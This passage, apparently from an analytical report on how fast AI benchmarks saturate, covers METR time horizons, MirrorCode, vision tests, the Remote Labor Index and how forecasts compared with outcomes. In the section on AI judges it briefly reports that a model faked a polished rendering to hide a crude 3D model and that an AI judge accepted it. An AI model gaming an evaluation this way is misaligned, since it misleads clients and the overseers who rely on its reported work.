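Each further success raises the estimated horizon by more than the one before. A model that solves all six tasks might have a horizon of 50 hours or 5,000, and the suite can't show which. METR's actual estimate also uses the shorter tasks, which steadies it somewhat, but Opus 4.6 solved more than 80% of the suite, leaving only a dozen or so tasks it couldn't do reliably. David Rein, who led the work on GPQA and now works at METR, wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." His colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours, the figure he remembered, to something like 8 or 20.

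The commenter who had doubted the 93.9% score had a method for converting SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons, based on when programmers had saved their work. The rise from 80.8% to 93.9% increased the estimated horizon from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. He had never published the method because he ran into the same difficulty. The test's true maximum score was unknown, so the horizons "could really be anything".

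### What METR expected, and what it did next

METR doesn't seem to have given a date by which models would outgrow the suite, but its trend line implied one. When METR introduced the measure, it found that horizons had doubled about every seven months. At that rate, models would have gone from o1's 40 minutes in December 2024 to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in about May 2027. Opus 4.6 came out fifteen months earlier, in February 2026. Even the low end of its interval, 5 hours, was about six months ahead of the trend. Models therefore improved faster than the original trend predicted, though the uncertainty makes it hard to say how fast.

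METR had anticipated this problem. In January 2026, shortly before Opus 4.6 came out, it released a larger suite. METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that even this suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and said it was working to raise the limit on what the suite could measure. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still uses the original method with the larger suite.

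*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* called for many more tasks of 16 hours to five days, and asked why METR hadn't already added them when it had enough money. It also argued that the published horizons might be too low because METR didn't test models in Claude Code or Codex, the harnesses that programmers use.

Lee points out that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. That is affordable, but few good programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do it. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work, and better models would keep coming out in the meantime.

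METR also checked whether better statistics would help. In March 2026 it found that treating every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task would lower the estimated horizons by 10–15%, and it thought more complex statistical models would probably not move the results outside the existing intervals. This is only mildly reassuring, because one interval runs from 5 to 66 hours and a different curve cannot make up for a lack of tasks that the AI model fails.

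METR's other response was to fund and help build a new benchmark with much larger tasks, which Rein (2026), in *MirrorCode*, announced in April.

### Rebuilding a program from the outside

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes tasks based on 25 programs, from small Unix utilities to interpreters for programming languages. For each program, the model gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy that it can run but not read. Without internet access, it has to write a new program whose output matches the original's exactly, including spaces.

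The copy makes this possible. For example, many versions of cal, a small Unix program that prints a calendar for any month, leave eleven days out of September 1752, when Britain changed calendars. A model can run the original for that month to see how the gap should look, then reproduce the layout. It can do this as often as needed, so it never has to guess what the person who set the task wanted.

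Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the model gets about two thirds of them. Epoch AI holds back the rest because a model that had every test could store the right outputs in a table. The grading software also moves the new program to a separate machine that has no copy of the original, so the new program can't pass by calling the original. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

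The benchmark also gives models far more inference compute than most software tests do. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. In a more typical run, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild gotree, a tool for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, but this is a guess, since no engineer was hired to try it. The best rebuilt versions of gotree failed one of 2,001 tests.

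### Tasks that models solved before the release

Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who did most of the work on MirrorCode, meant it to be very hard for AI and tried to allow for progress when he set the difficulty. Before MirrorCode's full release, he told Epoch AI, in the podcast in which Burnham defended GPQA, that many of the tasks from the project's early phase were already saturated. He concluded that even a designer who allows for progress "might still be underestimating it".

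At that time, the largest program that models could definitely rebuild was a C program of about 16,000 lines that converts Markdown, a simple format for web text. They had made substantial progress on Pkl, a programming language from Apple, but couldn't finish it within a billion tokens. Adamczewski guessed that they would succeed with more tokens, though he was very uncertain. By the release in June 2026, Opus 4.7 had rebuilt Pkl.

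He declined to predict when models would saturate the rest. He was torn between surprise at what they had already done and a feeling that it would be crazy for AI to rebuild software that had taken hundreds of people many years. He cared less about the date than about how large a project a model could handle. In principle, he could add programs as large as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code.

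Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that, at release, models solved 17 of the 25 programs perfectly in at least one run and passed over 99% of the tests for another four. Models struggled most with ruff, which checks Python code for mistakes. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, mostly by rebuilding simple programs such as a calendar utility.

Opus 4.7 had the top score, 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. That is lower than 17 out of 25 because it measures how often one model succeeds, while the 17 include every program that any model solved at least once. The Decoder also reported that every model still failed on the most complex tasks. This is true of ruff but not of all large programs, given the success with Pkl.

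Since the release, Epoch AI has made its leaderboard harder. It dropped the small programs and now runs 15 medium and large ones, each in two programming languages, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The new scores aren't comparable with those in the original paper. Epoch AI still describes MirrorCode as "not fully solved", and GPT-6 Astra reportedly did worse on it than the older Claude Fable 5. That would fit Jaeho Lee's finding in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 164 on Epoch AI's combined index of software tests, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

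MirrorCode therefore hasn't clearly reached the end of its life under the scoring rule, and it has no measured human baseline. Its scores may also slightly overstate the models' ability, because the original programs are public and models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI tested for memorisation and found that models had rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they seemed to have memorised. It concluded that memorisation wasn't the main reason for the results but might have helped.

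### Do precisely specified tasks fall sooner?

Adamczewski thought the precision of the tasks was a large part of why models did so well. On a MirrorCode task, the model has the exact output that each input should produce, so it can check how far it has got and what is still wrong. By summarising its earlier work, it can keep going through many times more text than it can hold at once. Timothy Lee describes ordinary jobs as very different, because the goal may change halfway through, the work depends on other people, and colleagues may not agree afterwards on whether it was done well.

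Meta's ProgramBench, released in May 2026, gives some idea of how models perform with a thinner specification. Models again have to rebuild programs from a running copy, 200 in all, but they get documentation and none of the example tests that MirrorCode provides. Mercor's *ProgramBench* reports a top score of 4.3% on a set of 100 of these tasks. *ProgramBench Vetted*, by Vetto, reports that the four models in the original study spent between 23% and 34% of their actions probing the program to find out what it did.

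But ProgramBench also limits a model to six hours and a thousand steps. Opus 4.7 needed 14 hours for gotree, so it would have run out of time on that program however good the documentation was. ProgramBench includes some enormous programs too, such as the video tool FFmpeg. Precision is therefore only one of several possible reasons for the large gap between 4.3% and 56%.

Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel, allows a closer comparison because it scores the same work in two ways. A "basic" solve means that the code works. A "tasteful" solve also has to satisfy a judge of its design. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports these figures from July:

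| Model | Basic solves | Tasteful solves | Share of basic score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

Some drop was inevitable, since an extra requirement can only lower a score, but the order of the models also changed. GPT-5.5 ranked first at writing code that worked and last at writing code the judge liked. Progress on the precise part of a task evidently doesn't bring the same progress on the rest. But two of the models kept nearly two thirds of their score, so taste isn't beyond the reach of current training methods.

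Other companies report low scores on work with unstated requirements. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects wrote criteria for whether they would accept a change. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5% in October, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports a top score of 38.8%, from Claude Fable 5.1, on private code that the company licensed from businesses. The model has to work out each business's rules from the existing code, and can't have seen the solutions in training.

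These figures need some caution. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, argues that human intervention is still often necessary because models misjudge what users want. But the tasks in the new version of its test are also much larger than before, which would lower scores by itself. Real-SWE has only ten tasks. All of these tests are newer than SWE-bench, and designers rarely publish a new test that models already pass. SWE-bench scores were also low at first, and a sceptic in October 2023 could have cited the 1.96% result as proof that models couldn't handle real code.

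The better argument for Adamczewski's view compares tasks from the same few months. In the summer of 2026, models could rebuild a program that might take an engineer weeks, yet the best model produced a working and well-designed result on less than a third of Senior SWE-Bench's tasks. If length were the main difficulty, models should have done better on Senior SWE-Bench's shorter tasks. A task's precision seems to matter more than its size, at least for models that can work for days without losing track.

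The same gap appears outside programming. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its general capability index.

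## Tests of vision, trick questions and freelance work

In May 2026, Epoch AI suggested several ways to write a reasoning test that models had not yet saturated. A designer could add images, make the tasks longer, accept answers that are hard to grade, or ask for something no human expert can do, such as solving an open problem in mathematics. Tests with images or human judges may well have remained unsaturated, therefore. Trick questions, which people find easy, may well have too.

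### Everyday questions with traps

SimpleBench, from 2024, has more than 200 multiple-choice questions that test reasoning about space and time, social situations and deliberately misleading wording. The questions are text only and need no more than high-school knowledge. Epoch AI mentions a similar question, which asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the short distance makes walking look sensible and some models recommend it.

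Philip, who makes the AI Explained videos, put people at 90% or more and frontier models below 50% on an early web page for *Simple Bench*. The designers later measured a human baseline of 83.7%, and o1-preview, one of the first 13 models they tested, scored 41.7%. They expected models to improve but gave no date, so their prediction could not be proved wrong.

By late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%, and Claude Fable later scored 81.9%, about four questions short of the human baseline. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, that baseline comes from only nine people, who answered just some of the questions. If individual scores typically differ from the average by ten points, an average over nine people is uncertain by more than three points. Claude Fable may therefore already match or slightly outperform ordinary people.

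Strictly speaking, it had passed neither the baseline nor 85%, so SimpleBench lasted until at least mid-2026. That is about two years, roughly as long as GPQA stayed useful.

It is unclear why people lose 16 points on questions meant to be easy. They may have been careless, or some official answers may be debatable. Philip kept the questions private, so outsiders can't check. Epoch AI doubts that the remaining traps matter much in practice, because a model that falls for one during a longer task would probably notice the mistake and correct it.

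### Visual questions

ZeroBench is a visual test released in February 2025. Its designers wanted it to stay relevant for longer than earlier visual tests, so they chose only questions that no model of the time could answer. The 0% score at release was a result of that choice, much as the low starting scores on Humanity's Last Exam were a result of how its questions were selected. Without a recent score from the leading models, we can't say that ZeroBench has lasted. Newer tests give better evidence on whether vision is still hard for models.

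Epoch AI staff tried an informal test at a retreat. They laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models which step of the instruction manual first used each part. The best models scored around 40%. People could apparently do the task in well under half an hour, though Epoch AI had no strong human baseline.

*TuringSpace* (2026) uses spatial puzzles that a model solves by clicking and dragging on a screen. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Of all failures, 57.1% happened because models misread the picture, most often by misjudging depth. Only 7.4% came from how models acted on the screen, though every click and drag landed where the model aimed. Showing models the result of an action didn't help much, since they misread that picture too.

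The same analysis gives some reason to expect progress. Perception errors account for 39 of the 56 extra failures that separate Gemini 4 Argon from GPT-6 Astra, so one leading model already perceives these scenes considerably better than another.

In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual intuition, 24 models failed a total of 8,573 first attempts. Errors in visual perception caused 53% of these failures. Errors in inferring things the picture doesn't show directly, such as a person's intention, caused 41%, and errors in abstract reasoning caused 5%. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason, which suggests a shared weakness rather than chance. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 questions chosen because people find them easy.

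All these tests are designed to find visual weaknesses, so they will find some. All but the furniture exercise are also only weeks old. They show that vision is still a weak point in late 2026, but not that vision tests last longer than other tests.

### Right once, or right every time

A model that is able to do a task can still fail it fairly often. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured ability and reliability separately. The test, released on 24 November, has 544 simple questions, some with pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

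The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues kept an original only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This filter is much weaker than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, which helps explain why the best models' scores started so high.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100% on the most lenient measure, which required at least one correct answer in each family of question variants. But they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

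An invented example shows how 97% can turn into something like 86%. Suppose a model answers 400 questions, in 100 families of four, and gets 12 wrong:

| Where the 12 errors fall | Single-try score | Families with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| One error in each of 12 families | 97% | 88% |
| Four errors in each of 3 families | 97% | 97% |

The real results look more like the first row. The errors are spread across many families that the model can mostly handle, so a user can't easily tell in advance which questions it will get right.

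Asking the same model a visual question again is a poor way to catch its mistakes. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found that when a model overlooked an object in a picture, it usually overlooked it again on every later call. A second model was more useful. When models had to click on a point in an image, two calls to GPT-6.1 chose the same wrong point in 83% of its errors, compared with 39% when a different model made the second call.

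Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test. Extra reasoning when answering also helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. Longer chains of thought had brought large gains on GPQA, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-1, so a weakness they don't fix is probably a real difficulty and not just a lack of compute.

Even so, the exam doesn't count as a test that has held up. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader, with 92.4% on the consistent measure, so the model was above 85% on both measures when the exam came out. The remaining errors could still matter a great deal to someone who wants to automate a task without checking every result.

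### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also built Humanity's Last Exam. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 240 projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours and cost more than $10,000.

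In one project, a client has an engagement ring with a rectangular stone and wants to see it with a marquise cut, a pointed oval. The AI model gets a photograph and a table of measurements, and has to produce a new 3D model of the ring and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold.

Three people compare each of the model's results with the freelancer's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The model gets credit only if a majority judges its work at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement this high is easy to reach when almost everything fails. Two judges who each accepted 3% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

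The human score is 100% by definition, because the freelancer's own work is the standard. Nobody appears to have measured how often a second freelancer would match the first, but the figure would surely be below 100%. No single person could do all 23 kinds of work.

At release in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, scored 2.5%. Some failures were basic, such as corrupt files or a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues wrote that AI was "far from capable" of doing such varied work on its own. This was a fair description of AI at the time rather than a forecast, and they also noted that newer models came steadily closer to finishing the projects.

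The rise since then has been fast. Multiplying each percentage by 240 gives the number of projects completed:

| Date | System | Score | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| By November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
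| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists the scores up to Fable 5. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports the last two, which come from Anthropic's published comparisons. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Fable 5 first appeared with a score of 16.1% because the testers had completed only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model.

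Some of the improvement came from the harness. The original budget was $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a later setup with $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and up to 24 hours of working time. The models could operate more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The Center ran only the new models with this setup, so its effect on the scores is unknown. But it can't explain the whole rise, because Fable 5 scored nearly twice as much as Opus 4.8 in a similar harness.

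Hinchcliffe notes that the top score has doubled about every three months, but warns against extending this trend. Two more doublings would take the score above 100%. Log-odds are a better guide, and the record's log-odds rose by about 2.0 in the first eight months and by another 1.3 in the next four or five. At that pace the record would reach 85% around the summer of 2027, about 21 months after release. This forecast is weak because it rests on only three points, but progress on the index would have to slow considerably for it to outlast SWE-bench, which lasted thirty months.

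High scores would not mean that AI could do these jobs from start to finish. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that required talking to clients or working in a team.

### Difficulty, attention and faulty items

Human judging makes a test harder to train for. A developer can check a mathematical answer millions of times at almost no cost, but three people need several minutes each to judge one freelance project. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) argues that benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

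An AI judge would be cheaper than human ones, but the Center for AI Safety found that its own accepted far too much work from newer models. It had adjusted the judge to match human decisions on older models, but the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom, then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and training a model with a judge that doesn't would reward such fakes.

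However, the score soon rose despite the difficulty of judging. Anthropic now uses the index to compare its models with competitors' models, so lack of attention is becoming a less plausible explanation for the remaining failures. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the new models' improvements, which probably helped with the design projects.

Faulty items explain little of the remaining gap on Humanity's First Exam, where single-try scores already reach 98%. They could explain more of the gap on SimpleBench. On the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues double-checked all the work judges had accepted but don't describe a similar check of all the rejected work, so any remaining errors would tend to make the scores slightly too low.

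The length of a project doesn't explain its difficulty either. On METR's software tasks, models fail more often as the work gets longer. On the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a person needed increased. Models could finish coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

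All-or-nothing scoring probably matters more. A client may reject a whole project over one serious flaw, much as one wrong answer in Humanity's First Exam fails a whole family of questions. Suppose a project has 20 independent requirements and a model must meet all of them. A model that met each requirement about 83% of the time would complete 2.5% of such projects, and one that met each about 96% of the time would complete 41.3%. Scores on such a test can stay near zero while models improve a great deal, and then rise quickly. By contrast, Hong and colleagues gave partial credit for tasks from their own office, and the best models averaged 65%.

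## Designers' expectations compared with outcomes and with other forecasts

The table below compares what people expected of fourteen tests with what happened. "Near-saturation" is the date a model first passed 85% or the human baseline.

| Test | Who expected what, and when | Kind of expectation | First large jump | Near-saturation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Tao, November 2024: the hardest problems would resist AI for "several years at least" | Quoted expert | December 2024 | June 2026 | Too slow |
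| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Besiroglu, late 2024: 25% by the end of 2025, with an interval of 14–60% | Designer's dated forecast | December 2024 | June 2026 | Right, within the interval |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Besiroglu, after o3: above 80% within "a year or two" | Designer's dated forecast | December 2024 | June 2026 | Right |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | No stated horizon. Epoch AI, December 2024: solving it would take the ability of a top mathematics department | Inference | June 2026 | June 2026 | Probably too slow |
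| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Epoch AI, January 2026: AI would probably solve such problems soon | Designers' undated remark | March 2026 (first solution) | Not reached | Right |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Knoop, June 2024: nobody would reach 85% in 2024, and a solution would take years | Organiser's dated forecast | December 2024 | December 2024 | Too slow, except for 2024 under contest rules |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Chollet, June 2024: doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year | Designer's dated forecast | December 2024 | December 2024 | Too slow |
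| ARC-AGI-2 | No stated horizon. The prize rules left room for more than two years | Inference | Late 2025 | Early 2026, or December 2026 in the contest | Somewhat too slow |
| ARC-AGI-3 | No stated horizon. The foundation planned one new version a year | Inference | July 2026 | September 2026 | Too slow |
| GPQA | No stated horizon | None | September 2024 | September 2024, though still useful until late 2025 | None |
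| Humanity's Last Exam | Phan and colleagues, January 2025: above 50% by the end of 2025 was plausible | Designers' dated forecast | February 2025 | Not by early 2026 | Roughly right, slightly too fast without tools |
| SWE-bench | Jimenez and colleagues, October 2023: useful "in the long term" | Designers' undated remark | 2024 | April 2026 | Roughly right |
| METR's task suite | No stated horizon. The trend implied a 12-hour time horizon in May 2027 | Inference | None clear | Early 2026, when the suite ran short of hard tasks | Too slow |
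| MirrorCode | No stated horizon. Adamczewski declined to predict | None | Before release | Not clearly reached | None |
| SimpleBench | No stated horizon | None | By late 2025 | Not by mid-2026 | None |
| ZeroBench | No stated horizon | None | Unclear | Unclear | None |
| Remote Labor Index | No stated horizon | None | During 2026 | Not by November 2026 | None |

Models beat expectations on six of the fourteen tests. ARC-AGI-1 is the only one of the six where the people behind the test made dated forecasts that proved wrong. Knoop and Chollet made these forecasts on the same podcast without giving probabilities, and Chollet said he might be wrong. For FrontierMath's original tiers, the mistaken expectation was Tao's, and he had only reviewed some of the problems. For the other four tests, the expectations are inferred from a comparison, a set of prize rules, a release plan and a trend line.

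The designers' other three dated forecasts were largely accurate. Both of Besiroglu's came true, and the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, if anything, slightly overestimated the models. Five dated forecasts about three tests are a very small sample, but they don't support the common impression that designers regularly predicted their tests would last years, only for them to last months.

### A designer and a crowd on the same question

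FrontierMath allows the fairest comparison, because Besiroglu and several hundred outsiders all forecast the best score on it by the end of 2025. The outsiders answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. OpenAI announced o3 in the middle of this period, so the organisers could compare forecasts made before and after the announcement.

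The respondents were hardly sceptics. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
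| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* called the combined forecasts "about right on benchmarks". The combined FrontierMath forecast of 40% looks almost perfect, partly by luck, because it combined two groups that had erred in opposite directions. The median forecast before OpenAI announced o3 was about 30 points too low, which puts it near 11%. The median afterwards was about 10 points too high, or near 50%. If OpenAI had waited until February to announce o3, the survey's forecast would have been much too low.

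Besiroglu also made his forecast of 25% before o3. It was about 16 points too low, roughly half the error of the respondents who answered at that stage. He knew the problems much better than they did and expected models to improve faster.

Respondents' 80% intervals were reasonably well calibrated. Of the 132 valid intervals for FrontierMath, 76.5% contained the result. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% did.

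### Did forecasters overshoot after o3?

Judged by the published scores, they expected too much. Epoch AI's reviewer had made the same mistake in May 2025, when he expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year. He thought even 75% was reasonable because about three quarters of the problems were below research level. He later concluded that he had read too much into o3.

Part of the error arose because respondents started from OpenAI's figure of about 25%, but the survey's organisers used Epoch AI's test to settle the question. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%, so the true starting point was lower than respondents had thought.

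Errors in the benchmark affect the comparison even more. Epoch AI scored the survey before its audit found errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems. A perfect model would have scored only about 57% on the original Tiers 1–3, so a score of 40.7% could correspond to as much as 71% on sound problems. Respondents who forecast 50% may therefore have estimated the models' ability about right, or even underestimated it, and been wrong mainly about the quality of the test, in which case the Epoch AI author conceded too much.

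### The prediction markets

In November 2024, traders on Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?* gave this a 62% chance, according to a commenter on the benchmark's launch who found the figure surprising. To score above 85%, a model had to solve at least 40% of the hardest quarter of the problems. Traders therefore thought it more likely than not that AI would solve many of the problems Tao had in mind within about three years.

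The traders were closer than Tao, though they also expected progress to be a little slower than it was. If the chance was the same every month, their 62% by the end of 2027 implies even odds by about February 2027. Models started from 2%, so success was less likely in the early months, and the traders' implied date was probably later. Claude Fable 5 passed 85% in June 2026.

The price rose after o3 and then fell. A version of the market that used cash prizes stood at 78% when Manifold closed it in February 2025. By July the play-money price was 58%, slightly lower than before o3.

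One trader who checked whether faulty problems might make 85% impossible found Epoch AI's estimate that 1 problem in 20 had errors, and concluded that the score "definitely looks reachable". On the Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which resolved to "no", someone gave a probable error rate of 10% as a reason for doubt. Both figures were far too low. A model that gave only correct answers could not have come close to 85% on the original test, so anyone who bet on that score was unknowingly relying on Epoch AI to repair the test in time.

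This makes the prices from spring 2026 hard to judge. In April, two months before an AI scored above 85%, Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* stood at 35%. Epoch AI didn't announce its findings about the errors until May, and the record of 50% was already close to the most that the old answer key allowed, so the price may have been more reasonable than it now seems.

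Probabilities also differed widely between small markets on nearly the same event. On 19 April, Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* stood at 45%, while traders in its *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave an 86% chance that the score on Tiers 1–3 would reach 80%. A writer could have quoted either figure as what "the market" expected.

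For Tier 4, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* market forecast the best score at the end of 2026. In May, they thought a score between 60% and 70% most likely and gave only a 4% chance to 90% or more. GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% by September. On 12 September, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, the same model solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The market's rules allowed for an updated version of the test, which gave traders some, but evidently not enough, reason to consider that the test might be repaired.

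Forecasters did better on the unsolved problems. In the Metaculus question *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, 118 people forecast how many problems the official list would show as solved by AI on 1 May 2026. They gave about a 63% probability to "one or fewer", which was correct.

### Expert panels and superforecasters

Most forecasters with no special connection to a benchmark expected slower progress. For example, the professional forecasters Steinhardt's team paid in 2021 predicted far lower scores on MATH than models achieved.

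A larger tournament in 2022 had the same problem. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects of the questions and others "superforecasters", who have excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* lists the average probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

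| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the IMO by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters did worse on all four questions, so general forecasting skill did not make up for knowing less about the field. But the questions are not independent, since anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have missed all four.

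The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel of experts still underestimated progress at the end of 2025. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025.

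The forecast was less wrong than the 33% score makes it look. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no AI had solved before. The forecast was still poor, because what it predicted for five years ahead happened within weeks.

Earlier in 2025, only 23% of the same panel's experts thought models would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. That July, traders on Manifold put the probability of a score above 85% before 2028 at 58%, with a deadline almost three years earlier than the panel's. Besiroglu's "year or two" was much more accurate than the panel's forecast, and even Tao's "several years" was not unusually cautious by comparison.

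On FrontierMath, designers forecast no worse than other informed people, and Besiroglu did better than most. The experts they quoted did worse than the traders. The comparison is less favorable to the people running ARC-AGI-1, because Patel's friends had already foreseen the approach that succeeded.

### The first jump and the finish

In forecasts made within two months of each other, survey respondents underestimated the first large jump in FrontierMath scores and then overestimated the progress that followed. Before o3, they expected a score of about 11% by the end of 2025, and a model exceeded that a year early. After o3, they expected about 50% by the same date, and models reached that a few months late, in spring 2026.

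Traders on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* lowered their forecasts during the year. In February 2025 they gave a 59% chance to a score of at least 50%. By October they gave a 57% chance to a score below 35%, when the best single run in Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* had scored 29%. The result was 40.7%, in a range they had given a 12% chance in February and a 9% chance in October. The 22 forecasters on Metaculus' question of the same name came much closer, with an estimate of 42.4%.

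Most people answered the AI Digest survey after scores on SWE-bench Verified had already made their first jump. Respondents expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, partly because scores on other benchmarks had risen quickly once they passed the middle of the range. The record at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, about 7 percentage points below the forecast. It reached 93.9% in April 2026, so scores passed the forecast level about four months late at most.

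Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, also erred in both directions. She placed third in the AI Digest survey with forecasts registered a week before o3. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had been too optimistic on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She called this the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be.

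On 14 January 2026 she forecast that the longest time horizon on METR's suite would be 24 hours by the end of the year, and probably between 15 and 40 hours. A few weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she noted that the suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She now guessed that the true longest time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, although METR might have no tasks long enough to measure it.

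The time between a benchmark's first jump and its finish varied too much for the first date to predict the second. The two dates were the same for ARC-AGI-1, 40 days apart for ARC-AGI-3, and 18 months apart for FrontierMath's original tiers. Humanity's Last Exam had its first jump within two weeks of release, but models without tools still scored about 38% a year later.

### Which predictions people repeat

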